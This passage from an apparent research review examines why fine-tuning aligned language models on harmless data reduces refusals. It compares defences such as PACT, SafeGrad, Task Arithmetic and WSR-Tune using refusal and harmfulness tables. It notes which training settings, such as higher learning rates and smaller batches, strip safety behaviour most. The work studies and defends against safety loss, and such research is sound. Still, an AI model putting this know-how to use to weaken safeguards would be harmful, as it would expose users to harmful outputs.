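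Similarity between datasets cannot fully explain the loss of safety behaviour, because the same code data lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 64.5 points and Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3. Results for mathematics data also conflict. It did the least damage overall in Seth and colleagues' experiments, but in Springer and colleagues' it was the most damaging of three harmless datasets for Qwen3-1.7B. Training with LoRA on 100 mathematics problems raised that model's average harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, while training on summaries of conversations raised it to 2.07. The two studies used different models, amounts of data and tests, any of which could explain the conflict. A useful measure of overlap has to account for the model as well as the data.

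Under any of these accounts, training settings affect how much safety is lost. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002 and with batches smaller than the recommended 128. Higher rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. A higher rate makes each step larger, and batches of 16 give eight times as many steps per epoch as batches of 128, so both changes let the weights move further. Training for more epochs did not consistently increase harm, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

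Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the learning rate. *AsFT* (2025) found that two defences that add special training data worked well only within a narrow range of rates, and that harmful answers rose rapidly outside it. As with CLIP, someone who tunes the rate only for task performance may not notice this rise.

### Adding refusals and merging weights

Remedies can help test these accounts, since each suggests where an intervention should work. The simplest remedy is to add refusals of harmful requests to the fine-tuning data. In the small model, this gives c a gradient and stops b from falling unopposed. In the distortion theory, it brings harmful requests into the training span. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 such examples to Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers was 31.8 percent without the added examples and 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1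 percent with them, compared with 5.5 percent for the original model. The added refusals therefore recovered less than half of the loss. Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the original model's more elaborate safety training.

Merging weights is a repair after the fact. Seth and colleagues tested one kind, Task Arithmetic, which adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(merged) = θ₁ + (θ(safer) − θ₀)

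Here θ₀ denotes the aligned model's weights, and θ(safer) denotes those of a copy trained further on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Unlike WiSE-FT, this method keeps the whole task update.

They compared Task Arithmetic with two methods that require training. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning but removes the parts of each task gradient that conflict with safety. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the fine-tuned model against harmful answers. The table gives average refusal rates in percent.

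| Model and data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Nine of the twelve repaired models refuse more often than the original did. A method that only undid the damage from fine-tuning should stop near the original rate, so these methods must be adding new safety behaviour. Their success is therefore weak evidence about distortion, or even about the value of staying close to the aligned model. The repaired models may also refuse more harmless requests, which the average does not count.

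The repair methods differed widely in their effect on task scores, which refusal rates alone do not show. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeGrad scored 8.9 points higher in mathematics and 10.1 points higher in law than ordinary fine-tuning. SCRUB, another repair method, reduced the mathematics score to zero.

Several methods meant to limit the update did badly. One of them, Lisa, penalises movement of the weights, much like L2-SP. Seth and colleagues list it among seven methods that barely improved on undefended fine-tuning and did not work on other model families, where refusal rates were at most 22 percent. Here too, a penalty on distance can apparently hold the wrong weights in place.

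### Penalties on safety tokens and restricted updates

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. At every position in a training answer, it compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the aligned model's, but only for the 50 safety tokens:

loss = task loss + λ · difference in safety-token probabilities

This is static distillation applied to only a few output tokens. If safety depends mainly on those tokens, this should protect refusals while leaving the rest of the model free to learn the task.

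The table compares PACT with three other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, all using LoRA. Constrained SFT comes from the research on shallow alignment and limits how far the model moves from its initial state. Safe LoRA projects the low-rank update onto directions derived from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. *AsFT* penalises movement away from the direction of that difference, because in its experiments changes along the direction preserved safety while perpendicular changes quickly reduced it. A tenth of the training data in the mathematics test was harmful, while the news test used only harmless articles to sort by topic. "Harmful" is the percentage of requests in one test set that received a harmful answer.

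| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, harmful | News, accuracy | News, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 8.0 |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0 | 80.0 | 90.2 | 7.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 | 44.5 | 89.2 | 8.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 | 48.0 | 91.3 | 9.0 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 88.6 | 6.0 |

PACT has the best combination of scores when some of the data are harmful. With harmless data, ordinary fine-tuning hardly reduced safety, so there was almost nothing to preserve, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. These results therefore provide little evidence about the loss that Qi and colleagues discovered. The news task requires only a topic label, which may be too unlike a conversation to affect how the model answers requests.

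A breakdown of PACT's components also weakens the case for the 50 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained on news data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. With a penalty on all tokens, 73.0 percent of answers were harmful. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered this to 69.0 percent, and giving more weight to the most important ones lowered it to 51.5 percent. The largest drop, to 10.5 percent, came from calculating part of the aligned model's probabilities without showing it the request. This corrects for harmful requests in the training data, which can distort those reference probabilities, and it mattered more than which tokens the penalty covered.

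Restricting fine-tuning to low-rank updates does not reliably preserve safety by itself. Seth and colleagues used LoRA throughout and still saw large losses of safety. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, LoRA left Llama-3.2-3B almost as safe as before on three harmless datasets, with harmfulness scores of 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 1.11 originally. Full fine-tuning raised the scores to between 1.38 and 1.77. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods reduced safety by about the same amount.

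The choice of directions to protect seems to matter more. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) first tried freezing the individual weights most relevant to safety. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average rate of harmful answers across four types of harmful prompt was 53.8 percent with no weights frozen, 34.0 percent with a tenth frozen and 18.4 percent with half frozen.

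They then changed the coordinates in which they selected what to freeze. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects the activations that enter a layer when the model refuses harmful requests and finds the main directions U among them. It writes the layer's weights W as

W̃ = WU

so that each column of W̃ describes how the layer responds to one of these directions. Freezing the most safety-relevant tenth of the numbers in W̃ lowered the rate of harmful answers to 14.7 percent, better than freezing half of the original weights.

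This result bears on distortion more directly than the others do. In one layer, a training step changes the response to an activation h by

−η · Σₙ δₙ (xₙ·h)

where η is the learning rate, xₙ is the activation for training example n and δₙ is its error signal. If harmless training data produced activations orthogonal to those of harmful requests, every product xₙ·h would be zero. The layer's response to harmful requests would not change, and protecting it would achieve nothing. The benefit of WSR-Tune suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does alter how layers respond to harmful requests. That is interference between inputs that share directions, whereas distortion in the linear theory arises because unfamiliar inputs share none.

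### Measuring features on harmful and harmless prompts

An experiment could test the rival accounts by measuring feature change separately on harmful and harmless prompts. It would fine-tune an aligned model on harmless data, with several seeds and learning rates, until refusals clearly drop. It would need at least three groups of test prompts, similar in length and wording: harmless ones from the task, harmless ones unlike the task, and harmful ones. The second group would help show whether features changed differently because a prompt was harmful or because it was unfamiliar.

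Raw distances would mislead, as they did for image models. One could instead fit a linear map from the old features to the new ones on task prompts and apply it to the other groups. If the distortion account is right, the map should fail on unfamiliar prompts, whether harmful or not. If the shallow account is right, the map should work reasonably well on all three groups until the last layers, and a new probe on the features should still detect harmful requests. If fine-tuning erodes safety features in particular, the map should fail much more on harmful prompts than on other unfamiliar ones.

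Swapping layers between the aligned model and its fine-tuned version would test why fine-tuning reduces refusals. One swap would feed features from the fine-tuned model's early layers into the aligned model's later layers, and the other would do the reverse. If the first swap restores refusals, the fine-tuned features still carry the information needed to refuse. If it does not, fine-tuning has damaged those features.

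A further variant could reintroduce the random head by fine-tuning two copies of the aligned model on the same classification task, one with a new random head and one that answers in words through its existing output layer. The first copy would then get its original output layer back, so that both could be tested on harmful requests. If the first copy refused less often than the second after equal progress on the task, that would be evidence for the random-head mechanism in language models. A third copy, with a new head trained by linear probing before fine-tuning, would show whether LP-FT protects refusals as well as features.
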